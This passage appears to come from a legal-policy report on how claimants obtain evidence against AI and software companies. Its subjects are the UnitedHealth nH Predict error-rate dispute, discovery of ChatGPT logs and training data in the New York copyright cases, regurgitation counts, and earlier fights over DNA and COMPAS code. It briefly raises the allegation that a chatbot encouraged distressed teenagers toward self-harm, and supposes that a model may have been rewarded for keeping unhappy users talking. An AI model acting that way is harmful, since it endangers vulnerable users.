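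Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks got a different result the same year with more realistic prompts. When they added a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. A simple instruction not to discriminate had worked in plainer tests but no longer removed the bias. The models could also infer race from details such as the college a candidate attended.

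The two studies disagree about the treatment of Black men, so neither helps much in predicting how another model will respond to another prompt. A rejected applicant needs to test the employer's tool with the employer's settings and job description. Sending it hundreds of invented applications would waste recruiters' time and might breach the site's terms.

A paired test can also miss the kind of harm that disparate impact law covers. If a model marks down applicants for gaps in employment, it will disadvantage women who took time off to raise children. Swapping the name on an otherwise identical CV would not reveal this, because both versions have the same gap.

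### The 90% error rate

In July 2022 UnitedHealth stopped paying for the nursing home care of Gene Lokken, who was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, his estate and other patients or their representatives blame nH Predict, a model that estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing them with a database of six million others. They allege that UnitedHealth knows the model has a 90% error rate, the figure for which the case is famous.

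Nobody measured that rate by checking the model's predictions. The plaintiffs allege, "upon information and belief" and without citing a source, that internal appeals or administrative law judges reverse more than 90% of denials. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies this and adds that the figure appears to relate to the whole market for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's health insurance for older people.

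Even an exact figure would describe only the denials that patients appealed. If patients appeal a share a of denials and win a share r of those appeals, the share of all denials that would be overturned on appeal could be anywhere from ar to ar + (1 − a). The plaintiffs put a at about 0.2%, based on research on a different kind of insurance, the marketplace plans created by the Affordable Care Act. That gives a range from 0.2% to almost 100%. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. If a is 12% and r is 80%, the range is still about 10% to 98%.

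People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the reversal rate is likely to overstate the error rate for all denials. But some of the sickest patients may be unable to appeal, which would bias the estimate downward. A random sample of all denials avoids both biases. In 2022 the health department's inspector general reported on a sample of prior authorisation denials by large Medicare Advantage insurers, and expert reviewers found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's rules. Those denials date from June 2019, just before UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict, so the 13% figure doesn't measure that model's errors. But it suggests how far a reversal rate can be from the error rate for all denials.

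A reversal on appeal doesn't always prove a mistake, since the patient may have sent in new records. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth usually defaults or agrees to pay once an appeal reaches an administrative law judge. If so, reversals at that stage are better evidence of its legal tactics than of the model's accuracy. Among the plaintiffs, Glennette Kell won one appeal and lost the next, while Carol Clemens and Frank Perry lost theirs. An error rate for the model would also have to count the times it correctly predicted that a patient needed more care.

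The change in denials over time is better evidence. Senate investigators reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, and that denials of nursing home care rose about ninefold from 2019. The rise could have other causes, including the end of pandemic rules. Outsiders could check by comparing denials for nursing homes with those for rehabilitation hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it does not use the nH Predict model. If denials rose much less for the hospitals, the model would be a likelier cause. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites the Senate's finding but refuses the plaintiffs' request for documents on policies at rehabilitation hospitals because the model isn't used there.

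### The defence that a human decided

UnitedHealth says the model never made the decision. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* quotes a company statement that "Coverage decisions are only made by medical directors". State Farm similarly says its employees make the decisions, and SafeRent said landlords did. Companies use this defence to dispute causation, but it can also stop claimants from suing as a group, which matters because few individual claims are large enough to pay for the experts.

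The leading case is *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotion. Local managers had made those decisions at their own discretion, and the women had not shown that the managers exercised it in a common way. Their expert could not say whether stereotyping determined 0.5% of the decisions or 95%.

A model that scores everyone could count as the common practice that was missing in *Dukes*, which is why State Farm stresses its employees' discretion. In *Mobley*, Judge Lin treated Workday's recommendation system as a common practice even though employers used it in different ways. But she was applying the lenient early-stage test for a group age discrimination claim, and she can revisit the question after discovery.

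Human review doesn't necessarily remove a model's bias. If a model recommends rejecting 30% of older applicants and 20% of younger ones, and recruiters reverse one in ten of those rejections at random, the final rejection rates are 27% and 18%. Older applicants are still one and a half times as likely to be rejected. In a 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, 528 people chose between job candidates with advice from a simulated AI. Without biased advice, they chose candidates of different races equally often, but when the AI favoured one race, they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

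Claimants therefore need evidence of how often staff depart from the model. According to Potter, internal documents from naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built nH Predict, set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the length the model projected. In a separate suit against the insurer Cigna, patients allege that its doctors signed off on batches of denials at about one a second, a pace that would have left almost no time to read the files.

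The *Lokken* plaintiffs could also cite UnitedHealth's promise in its insurance documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about care. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of their seven claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. The two contract claims survived because the court could decide them by checking whether UnitedHealth had done what it promised in those documents.

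The main question for trial is now whether humans made the decisions. Judge John Tunheim did not decide at the pleading stage whether nH Predict was only a guide. The plaintiffs no longer need the 90% figure to prove a breach, because if the model took the physicians' place, UnitedHealth broke its promise even if every prediction was right. The plaintiffs can also argue that the same promise and the same alleged process raise a common question under *Dukes*.

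The contract claims have drawbacks. "Clinical services staff" is broader than "physicians", so UnitedHealth may argue that a care coordinator who follows the model still counts. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused to order production of the model's source code and data because they weren't relevant to the alleged breach of contract. She did, however, order production of documents on how the model works and how the company rewarded staff.

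The plaintiffs also need to show a loss that all the patients share. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026), they argue that all the patients overpaid for a review process they didn't get, an argument that would avoid a separate medical inquiry for each patient. In September 2026 Elkins let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator.

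No court has yet allowed the case to proceed as a class action. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set December 31, 2026 as the deadline for requesting class-action status and December 2027 as the date to be ready for trial. In September, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and told the parties to propose changes to the other deadlines.

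## Logs, training data and internal documents obtained through the courts

The patients suing UnitedHealth will learn how nH Predict works only because a judge ordered the company to produce documents. Plaintiffs suing AI developers want similar orders for usage logs, training data and internal documents. They have argued over all three in *In re OpenAI*, which combines 16 copyright lawsuits in New York, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). Judge Sidney Stein presides, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles discovery.

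The news publishers in the case are the New York Times, the Daily News and seven other newspapers, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept, and Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and PCMag. They want to show how many of their articles OpenAI used for training and how often ChatGPT repeats them to users. An ordinary user could only guess at either number.

### Saving the logs

A company that expects a lawsuit must keep records that may be relevant. The Times sued in December 2023 and reminded OpenAI of this duty a month later, but the company kept erasing temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. In January 2025, the publishers asked Wang to make OpenAI keep everything. She refused, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. On May 13, she ordered OpenAI to start keeping all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

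OpenAI had objected that users own their conversations and that the order would make it keep chats they had chosen to delete. Stein upheld the order in June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). If he is right, the surviving chats understate the amount of copying. OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended that September.

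To see whether the deletions mattered, the court had OpenAI compare two samples of chats, and the results remain sealed. The protocol in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, one of the combined cases, set each sample at five million records, a size taken from the order in *Concord v. Anthropic*. OpenAI had to search users' prompts for the publishers' names, their web domains and the word "paywall". If one sample contained 300 hits, the other would need about 350 before chance became an unlikely explanation for the difference. The search would miss a user who pasted in the first paragraph of an article and asked for the rest.

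### How 1.4 billion chats became 20 million

OpenAI compresses old chats and cannot search their text without decompressing them, so OpenAI and the publishers agreed to use a sample. The publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion chats in May 2025, and OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers then asked the court for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024, but later accepted the 20 million. In August the publishers chose the chats from a list that showed dates and other details but no text.

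In October the two sides said they had found that they disagreed about which chats OpenAI would hand over. The publishers expected all 20 million, while OpenAI offered to run search terms and hand over only the chats related to the publishers' articles. In its objection to Stein, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that people ask ChatGPT about their immigration status, finances and relationships. The publishers' own expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of the chats would be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. In a letter to Wang, OpenAI (2025) noted that the Times had itself resisted handing over 82,150 logs from its staff's use of an AI tool, calling the request disproportionate.

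The publishers replied that the privacy concern was a pretext (News Plaintiffs, 2025). Wang ordered OpenAI in November to produce all 20 million logs, and she refused to reconsider. She observed that the company had already spent money removing identifying details from the whole sample, which suggested that it had meant to hand the sample over. OpenAI objected again in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), and Stein affirmed Wang's orders on January 5, 2026.

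ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein found Wang's orders neither clearly wrong nor contrary to law, the only grounds on which a district judge overturns a magistrate judge's discovery order. Wang had reasoned that even chats without any of the publishers' text could bear on fair use, since they show what people use ChatGPT for and whether its answers replace news articles. A search for the publishers' names would have left those chats out.

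*When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) lists three privacy safeguards that Stein relied on: the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order. He also distinguished ChatGPT users, who had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, from people whose phone calls the government had wiretapped. OpenAI had a fair point about *Concord*, which Wang relied on. According to OpenAI, Anthropic had volunteered its whole sample in that case, so the California court never had to weigh the users' privacy against the publishers' needs.

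Removing names protects people less than it seems to. In 2006 AOL published search records with numbers in place of users' names, and New York Times reporters identified one woman from her searches. A long conversation with a chatbot usually contains far more clues to a person's identity than a list of searches. The protective order probably protects users more than removing their names does.

Redaction can also remove too much. OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per chat. Wang called the data "unusable". The company produced a more readable version on January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering facts, although the publishers say it still hid some of their own names and web domains. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million chats, according to ChatGPT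 Is Eating the World (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) adds that these chats predate OpenAI's filter to block regurgitation.

### 24 copies in 20 million chats

In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that its expert had searched the 20 million chats for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of word-for-word regurgitation. The company repeated the figure in an October 23 brief, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

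The 24 copies amount to 1.2 per million chats. If they occurred independently, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.8 per million. At the same rate, a sample of 120 million chats would have contained about 144 copies and reduced the margin of error from about 40% to 16%. OpenAI also reported the rates that the publishers' experts had found.

| Whose expert | Copies per million chats, according to OpenAI |
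|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.2 |
| The Times and the Daily News group | 1.1 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.2 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.08 |
| The Intercept | 0.02 |

Each publisher's figure is smaller than OpenAI's, presumably because each expert looked only for that client's articles. If so, the four rates should be added, which gives about 1.4 per million, close to OpenAI's count. However, the experts did not all search the same chats. A single copy in 20 million chats would be 0.05 per million, so The Intercept's lower figure must come from a larger collection.

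OpenAI can argue that people hardly ever use ChatGPT to read old newspaper articles, and that such rare copying cannot have hurt the market for them. The publishers can reply that at 1.2 copies per million chats, a billion chats would contain about 1,200 copies, and OpenAI has stored tens of billions of chats. Copyright law has no permitted rate of infringement, so a publisher who proves one unlawful copy can win on that copy, however rare copying is. The rate matters more for fair use, where a court considers the effect on the market.

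The 1,200 copies in a billion chats are short, however. OpenAI says the longest that the experts identified were 29 and 43 words, and 43 words is about 5% of an 800-word article. Readers therefore did not get 1,200 whole articles for free. A court might also find that such short extracts were fair use, or too short to infringe at all.

The count also depends heavily on how a match is defined. At these lengths, it would be zero under the 100-word minimum that Ahmed and colleagues used for books. A search for identical words also misses close paraphrase, in which a chatbot keeps a reporter's structure and many of the phrases but changes a word in every line. Including close paraphrase would raise the count, perhaps by a lot. OpenAI notes that Stein has already rejected the claim that summarising an article's facts infringes copyright, but close paraphrase is a harder case.

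The sample contains only consumer chats that users hadn't deleted, so it leaves out some of the places where copying might be more common. The publishers say OpenAI told them that it doesn't control its business customers' chats and that it destroyed nearly all its API logs. A company that used the API to summarise news for thousands of clients would therefore not appear in the figures. Suppose also that users deleted a tenth of all chats, and that those were ten times as likely to contain a copied passage. The rate in the saved chats would still be 1.2 per million, but the rate across all chats would be about 2.3 per million, which is nearly double but still very low.

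OpenAI's expert also reviewed the 68 alleged copies that the first expert reports identified across all 108 million chats. He concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). This helps OpenAI against a separate claim that it concealed whose work it was using, but text can be a copy even when its source is obvious.

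Experiments on the models gave different results from the logs. OpenAI's expert tested 710 randomly chosen articles and got no copies in more than 68,000 replies. Replies about the same article aren't independent, so the 3/n rule has to use the number of articles. It gives 3/710, which means that up to about 0.4% of articles could still produce copies under the same prompts. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, so that share would be up to about 45,000 works.

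The publishers' experts tested the models much more aggressively. They sent more than 250 million prompts, some of them to models that the public can't use, and obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works they targeted, with an average of less than 4.4% of each. OpenAI presents these results as further proof that regurgitation is rare, but 2.6% of ten million articles is 260,000. Like the Times's original examples, these experiments show what the models retained rather than what users received.

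### Searching the training data

To win on training, the publishers have to show which of their articles OpenAI used. The easiest way to find out is a request for admission, which requires the other side to admit or deny a specific fact. A group of authors in the New York litigation asked OpenAI to admit or deny that it had used each of their works. In September 2024 the company told Wang that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently, and offered to let the other side search instead.

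The publishers' lawyers and experts had to travel to a single room in San Francisco and use laptops supplied by OpenAI. They reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. In November, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. The publishers told the court at the time that they had no reason to think it was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the publishers had requested and denied that any files were lost. The two sides then spent three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself, and the company produced results in June 2025.

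Even with access to the data, the experts had to decide what counted as finding an article. Searching for a newspaper's web addresses is quick, but it misses copies on other websites, and a page at the right address may have held only a notice asking the reader to subscribe. Comparing the text is more reliable. According to PPC Land, the Times and the Daily News group seek judgment without trial only for articles that pass two tests. At least 80% of the article's three-word sequences must appear in the defendants' copy, and the two texts must share a run of 16 words. The experts removed quotations before comparing the texts, since two reporters at the same press conference will write down the same quotes.

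An 800-word article contains 798 three-word sequences. Changing one word breaks three of them, so 54 scattered changes would bring a copy's match below 80%. A heavily edited version could therefore fail to match, as could a poor scan of an article from the 1950s. News agency reports could produce false matches, because a paper's copy of a report that ran in 50 newspapers would match even if OpenAI had used another paper's copy. The publishers would leave everything below the thresholds for a jury to decide.

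According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts contend that the company trained on 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works. OpenAI argues that there is no evidence it copied the other 4.5 million. But no amount of prompting could have identified 6.3 million articles individually, and membership inference could not have reliably identified even one.

### The motion for sanctions

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of this evidence. Their motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026) alleges that the company could search its data all along. It focuses on Project Giraffe, OpenAI's internal work on regurgitation. According to the publishers, the project's staff had built tools to search the training data for news articles, and by June 2023 had assembled 78 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI's witness, Vincent Monaco, swore in May 2025 that the company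 had no mechanism for searching a large set of chats for specific content. The publishers say he admitted otherwise under oath in April 2026.

The publishers also allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order, including about 5% of those they had chosen for the sample. OpenAI replaced these and another 731,402 chats that it said it had lost to a processing error. The publishers say the replacements make up 10% of the sample, but the figures in their motion put the share closer to 9%.

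The plaintiffs want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats, which would remove the 24-copy result from its defence. They also want the court to treat "substantial and systematic" regurgitation as established, tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of chats, and award them legal costs.

OpenAI responded in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It said it had spent millions of dollars on one of the largest productions in American litigation. OpenAI also argued that the publishers had misdescribed events and were complaining about routine practices, according to Mealey's' *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). It had earlier told the court that the Giraffe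 analysis addressed a different question from the one the publishers were asking.

That distinction may be real, since a tool that can search 78 million prepared chats can't necessarily search tens of billions of compressed ones. But it doesn't explain why the publishers had to wait until 2026 for an order to produce the 78 million. The publishers also allege that soon after the Times sued, OpenAI searched its API logs for the examples in the newspaper's complaint. Outsiders can't judge the most serious charge, because the parties have blacked out Monaco's key answers in the public version of the motion. In a public finding in March, Wang wrote that OpenAI had not properly prepared Monaco for his first deposition, and that its lawyers' objections and his answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" it.

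The proposed finding of "substantial and systematic" regurgitation goes well beyond what the replaced chats could support. If OpenAI replaced two million chats that had contained copies at ten times the usual rate, the original sample would have had about 46 copies instead of 24. The publishers have a better argument about the billions of other chats that OpenAI deleted, since nobody can now count any copies they contained.

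The motion was still undecided in September, when both sides asked for summary judgment. The publishers therefore pressed their claims about ChatGPT's outputs only against Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, and held back those against OpenAI. Judge Stein had not ruled on summary judgment by October 23, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

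### Records of how the developer got the data

The plaintiffs in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, who were authors, obtained records of where Anthropic's books came from. The records showed that a co-founder downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, a pirate site, in 2021, and that the company took at least two million more from another pirate collection in 2022. Anthropic later bought printed books and scanned them. The plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books, and they did not need to count its outputs.

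After Judge Alsup ruled that keeping a pirated library was not fair use, those records became central to the case. Catalogues of the pirate collections also helped the lawyers identify which books Anthropic had taken. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The authors obtained this settlement without showing that any of those books had affected any reply from a model.

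The New York publishers have looked for similar records. PPC Land reports that OpenAI obtained a collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies text to researchers. The licence allowed only non-commercial education, research and technology development in linguistics. OpenAI denies that it fine-tuned GPT-3 on this collection. Only documents and witnesses can settle whether OpenAI used the collection in ways the licence did not allow.

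For a family like the Raines, the equivalent might be the data OpenAI used to train GPT-4o to respond to distress, though they would not have to show that OpenAI stole it. If OpenAI's contractors had rewarded the model for keeping unhappy users talking, OpenAI's instructions to them would be better evidence of a design defect than thousands of test prompts.

### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Cen and colleagues identify seven advantages that developers have over claimants: access to models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. Most of these appear in the New York litigation. The publishers could afford the computing power for 250 million prompts, which would be beyond the means of an ordinary family. They still had to search on OpenAI's machines in a room run by the company, which told them that it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its chat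 logs.

Developers have good reasons to resist some requests. A rival could save a great deal of money by learning how OpenAI selects and filters its training data. The Times licenses its articles to one AI company while suing three others, and its experts may later work for other developers. Protective orders can reduce the risk by limiting access to outside lawyers and approved experts, but those experts will still remember what they read.

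Secrecy also burdens other claimants. A family suing OpenAI can read the publishers' motion but not the testimony it relies on, so each new group of claimants may have to fight for the same evidence again.

Complaints about expense are harder to assess, partly because OpenAI keeps its estimates secret. An exception is Monaco's August 2025 estimate that removing identifying details from 20 million chats would take one engineer three to four weeks at a fifth of their time, or three to four days' work, plus computing costs. Most of the expense seems to have come from legal disputes between the two sides. By the publishers' count, they had been through at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six settlement conferences before the sanctions motion. Discovery also burdens the claimant. In March 2026 OpenAI asked for the prompts behind the Times's original examples and wanted to question the consultant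 who worked on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test to help judges settle disputes over access early in a case. The test draws on the existing doctrines of relevance, necessity and proportionality, and starts from the legal claim to decide what access the claimant needs. They also argue one kind of access can often replace another. A claimant who cannot inspect a model's weights may learn as much from the logs, a user account and enough computing power to run tests. Earlier disputes over source code also raised the question of whether a substitute is good enough.

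Suppose the Raines asked for 10,000 chats that OpenAI's software had flagged for self-harm, with users' names removed. They could easily show that the chats are relevant, because a claim of defective design depends on how ChatGPT treats people at risk. The request also looks necessary. Testers can send invented messages to the public model, but they don't know what suicidal teenagers write, and they can no longer test GPT-4o in the app because OpenAI has removed it. OpenAI could instead offer to have an independent clinician read the chats on its premises and report only how many replies were harmful. That would give the family a failure rate but no examples to show a jury.

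Proportionality is the weakest part of the test, because a judge has to compare a benefit and a risk that nobody can measure well in advance. Statistics can help estimate part of the benefit. If 1% of the replies were harmful, 10,000 chats would give an interval of about 0.8% to 1.2%, and 1,000 chats would give about 0.5% to 1.8%. The judge could then ask whether the extra precision was worth exposing 9,000 more conversations. But this calculation requires a guess at the failure rate, which the family needs the chats to measure. It also can't measure the harm to a user whose sister recognises their story in a disclosed chat.

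The New York case shows how uncertain such guesses are. The publishers' expert predicted 200 to 1,200 relevant chats, and OpenAI's expert found 24 copies, though "relevant" is a broader category than "copied". The low count is now one of OpenAI's main arguments. The evidence was useful whichever side it favoured, so the low count does not show that the order was not worth the loss of privacy. To limit the damage from a bad guess, a judge who is unsure could order a small sample first and a larger one only if the result is too imprecise to decide the issue.

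### Internal documents and insiders

Logs and training data can show what a system did, but claimants need documents and witnesses to prove what people at the company knew or decided. They may not know what to ask for. The publishers first saw the name Giraffe in June 2024, in an attachment to an email that listed possible search terms for the company's files. They didn't connect the name to particular datasets until February 2025, and they got no explanation of what the datasets were for until Monaco's second deposition.

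Documents that surface in one lawsuit can also be obtained in another. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept a journal that became public knowledge through Elon Musk's suit against the company and Altman. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to give portions of it to the copyright plaintiffs. A private journal is strong evidence of what one executive thought at the time but weaker evidence of what the company decided. The same is true of an alarmed message from an engineer, whose colleagues may have investigated the problem and found nothing.

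Legal privilege lets companies withhold some of the most useful documents. These generally include tests that a company's lawyers requested to prepare for a lawsuit. OpenAI listed one item as prepared at the direction of its outside lawyers. Wang declined, at least for now, to make the company produce or list the regurgitation tests it had run since the suits began. The rule lets companies investigate their own products candidly once someone sues, but the injured person may never see the most thorough test of whether a model caused harm.

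Claimants can question employees under oath. When they question a company rather than an individual, the company must choose and prepare a witness to speak for it. Wang found that OpenAI had neglected this duty with Monaco. Former employees may know more and have less reason to protect the company. A confidentiality agreement generally doesn't excuse them from testifying if a court orders it, but it may stop them from coming forward, and lawyers can't subpoena a safety tester they don't know about.

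Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it and told them they could lose their vested shares if they refused. It dropped this practice after Vox reported it. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that, according to employees, OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week. The Raines repeat that allegation in their complaint. The allegation gives them something specific to ask for in discovery, although a newspaper's report of what unnamed employees said would not prove it at trial.

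Since January 2026, California has barred developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. The statute defines a catastrophe as an incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who feared that a chatbot was encouraging individual teenagers to kill themselves might have to rely on the state's older whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or a manager.

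Neither law clearly protects someone who takes the same concern to a claimant's lawyer or a private evaluator such as METR. Evaluators who work with a developer usually depend on what the company lets its staff tell them, and they may need its permission to publish, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. A court can order the same employees to answer a claimant's questions, but ordinarily only after the case has passed the pleading stage.

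## What earlier software cases show about access to code and test results

Criminal defendants were asking to see the code of programs whose results helped convict them years before anyone sued over a chatbot. The companies that owned the programs usually answered, as AI developers now do, that the material was a trade secret. In later disputes over cars and accounting systems, claimants sometimes got the code and sometimes made their case without it.

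### DNA software

A laboratory can compare a sample of one person's DNA directly with a suspect's. If the sample is tiny or mixes several people's DNA, analysts often use software to calculate a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the laboratory's data if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by the probability of the same data if an unrelated person did. TrueAllele, sold by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, calculates this ratio with about 170,000 lines of source code.

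In 2012 California charged Martell Chubbs with a 1977 murder. His lawyer said DNA was the only evidence against him. One laboratory calculated that about one in 10,000 African Americans would have the same DNA profile. Mark Perlin, who created the DNA analysis software TrueAllele, used it to calculate that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. Chubbs's lawyer asked for the source code so she could question Perlin about the difference. The trial judge ordered the prosecution to hand it over, and excluded the TrueAllele results when the prosecution refused.

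The California Court of Appeal reversed the order in *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), usually called *Chubbs*. It held that a party who wants a trade secret must make a "particularized showing" that the secret is relevant and necessary to the case. Chubbs's expert had written that only the code would let him check the analysis, but he had not explained what he would do with the code. The defence already had TrueAllele's manuals, patent documents and many published articles. Cybergenetics had also offered to run extra tests on a limited set of data from the defence.

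The court in *Chubbs* took its test from a civil suit over Firestone's tyre formulas, so a family suing a chatbot's developer in California can expect to face the same test. But *Chubbs* is an unpublished opinion, which lawyers there generally can't cite as precedent.

Corey Pickett, charged with a 2017 murder in Jersey City, asked for the same code. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division ordered disclosure of the code, bug reports, change logs and test records under a protective order. Pickett's expert, Nathaniel Adams, had submitted a 24-page declaration explaining which materials he needed and why he had to run the code as well as read it, an explanation that was missing in *Chubbs*.

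The prosecution relied on 36 validation studies, which check a program's answers on DNA samples. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written six of those and advised on the seventh. None of the 36 had examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method.

Adams had already reviewed a similar program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's medical examiner used in thousands of prosecutions. In 2016, a federal judge ordered the city to produce FST's code. The code contained an undocumented step that dropped some DNA locations from the calculation if certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division, this made FST overestimate the likelihood of guilt. Programmers may have added the step after a validation study, in which case the study tested a different program from the one used in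 court. The city stopped using FST.

The court's other example, TrueAllele's competitor STRmix, is weaker. The court first wrote that analysts had discovered errors in STRmix after its developer had to reveal the code, but later in the opinion it conceded that testing had found them first. STRmix (2021) also responded that the briefs in the case made some incorrect statements about its software. Finding the STRmix errors did not require reading the code, but FST is good evidence that reading code can reveal an error that validation studies missed.

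*Pickett* is also unusual. Cen and colleagues found 24 cases in which the parties disputed access to TrueAllele's source code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. Refusals were common whichever test for scientific evidence the court applied. The three exceptions are among the more recent cases, and in each the defence could cite errors that independent reviewers had found in comparable software.

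Those 21 refusals were not independent judgments. An early Pennsylvania decision relied on two studies that Perlin had co-written, and later courts relied on that decision without looking much further. The New Jersey judges called this a "house of cards". The criminal cases also don't apply directly to civil ones. The New Jersey judges stressed that Pickett's liberty was at stake, an argument a civil claimant can't make. But a civil claimant is usually suing the company that owns the secret, and civil discovery is generally broader.

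Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016, so no jury decided whether TrueAllele's figure was right. In a presentation by Cybergenetics (2022), the results of nine methods on his data range from about 10,000 to TrueAllele's 1.62 quintillion. Some simpler methods ignore part of the data, which explains much of the gap, but even the four highest results differ by a factor of up to 66. An expert can make this comparison without anyone's source code. It shows how much the answer depends on the choice of program, but not which program is right.

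### Seeing only your own score

In 2013, a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after reading a report that included his scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The program's owner kept its formula secret. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that the secrecy did not violate Loomis's right to be sentenced on accurate information. The court reasoned that he could see his scores and check the inputs, which came from his criminal record and questionnaire answers, and that earlier studies had found the program reasonably accurate.

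Checking the inputs would show whether a defendant's record included someone else's conviction, but not whether the formula gave too much weight to a correct answer or worked worse in Wisconsin than where researchers had studied it. The court recognised part of this problem. It required reports with COMPAS scores to include a warning to judges that the method was secret, that the scores drew on data about groups and that nobody had validated them on Wisconsin's population. It also said that judges could not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. But Loomis still could not find out whether the formula was wrong about him.

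Reporters at ProPublica partly got around the secrecy that year by obtaining the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county and checking who faced new charges within two years. Among people who did not, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a higher-risk score. The program's owner replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. These statements can both be true if the groups' overall rates of new charges differ. Loomis could not have discovered either fact from his own file, because both required comparing many defendants.

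In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), the applicants saw even less. Canadian immigration officers had refused them a study permit and a visa using Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that condenses applications and offers ready-made reasons for refusal. The applicants wanted to know whether Chinook had influenced the decision. According to Cen and colleagues, the judge accepted the government's description of Chinook as a way of organising information and did not order disclosure of the officer's notes or the spreadsheets, which the department deleted every day.

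### Toyota's throttle software

Jean Bookout's 2005 Toyota Camry sped out of control as she left an Oklahoma highway in September 2007. The crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Bookout and Schwarz's family blamed the car's throttle software, while Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. In 2011, NASA engineers reported that they could not find an electronic fault that would explain such accidents, although they did not rule one out.

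Michael Barr, the plaintiffs' software expert, had much longer than NASA to study the source code, which he and his colleagues read in a guarded room under strict confidentiality rules. He testified that an error in a single bit of memory could stop a task that helped control the throttle. The throttle could then stay open, and the software's safety checks might not catch the failure. Engineers had deliberately stopped the task in a similar Camry and confirmed that the driver could lose control of the throttle.

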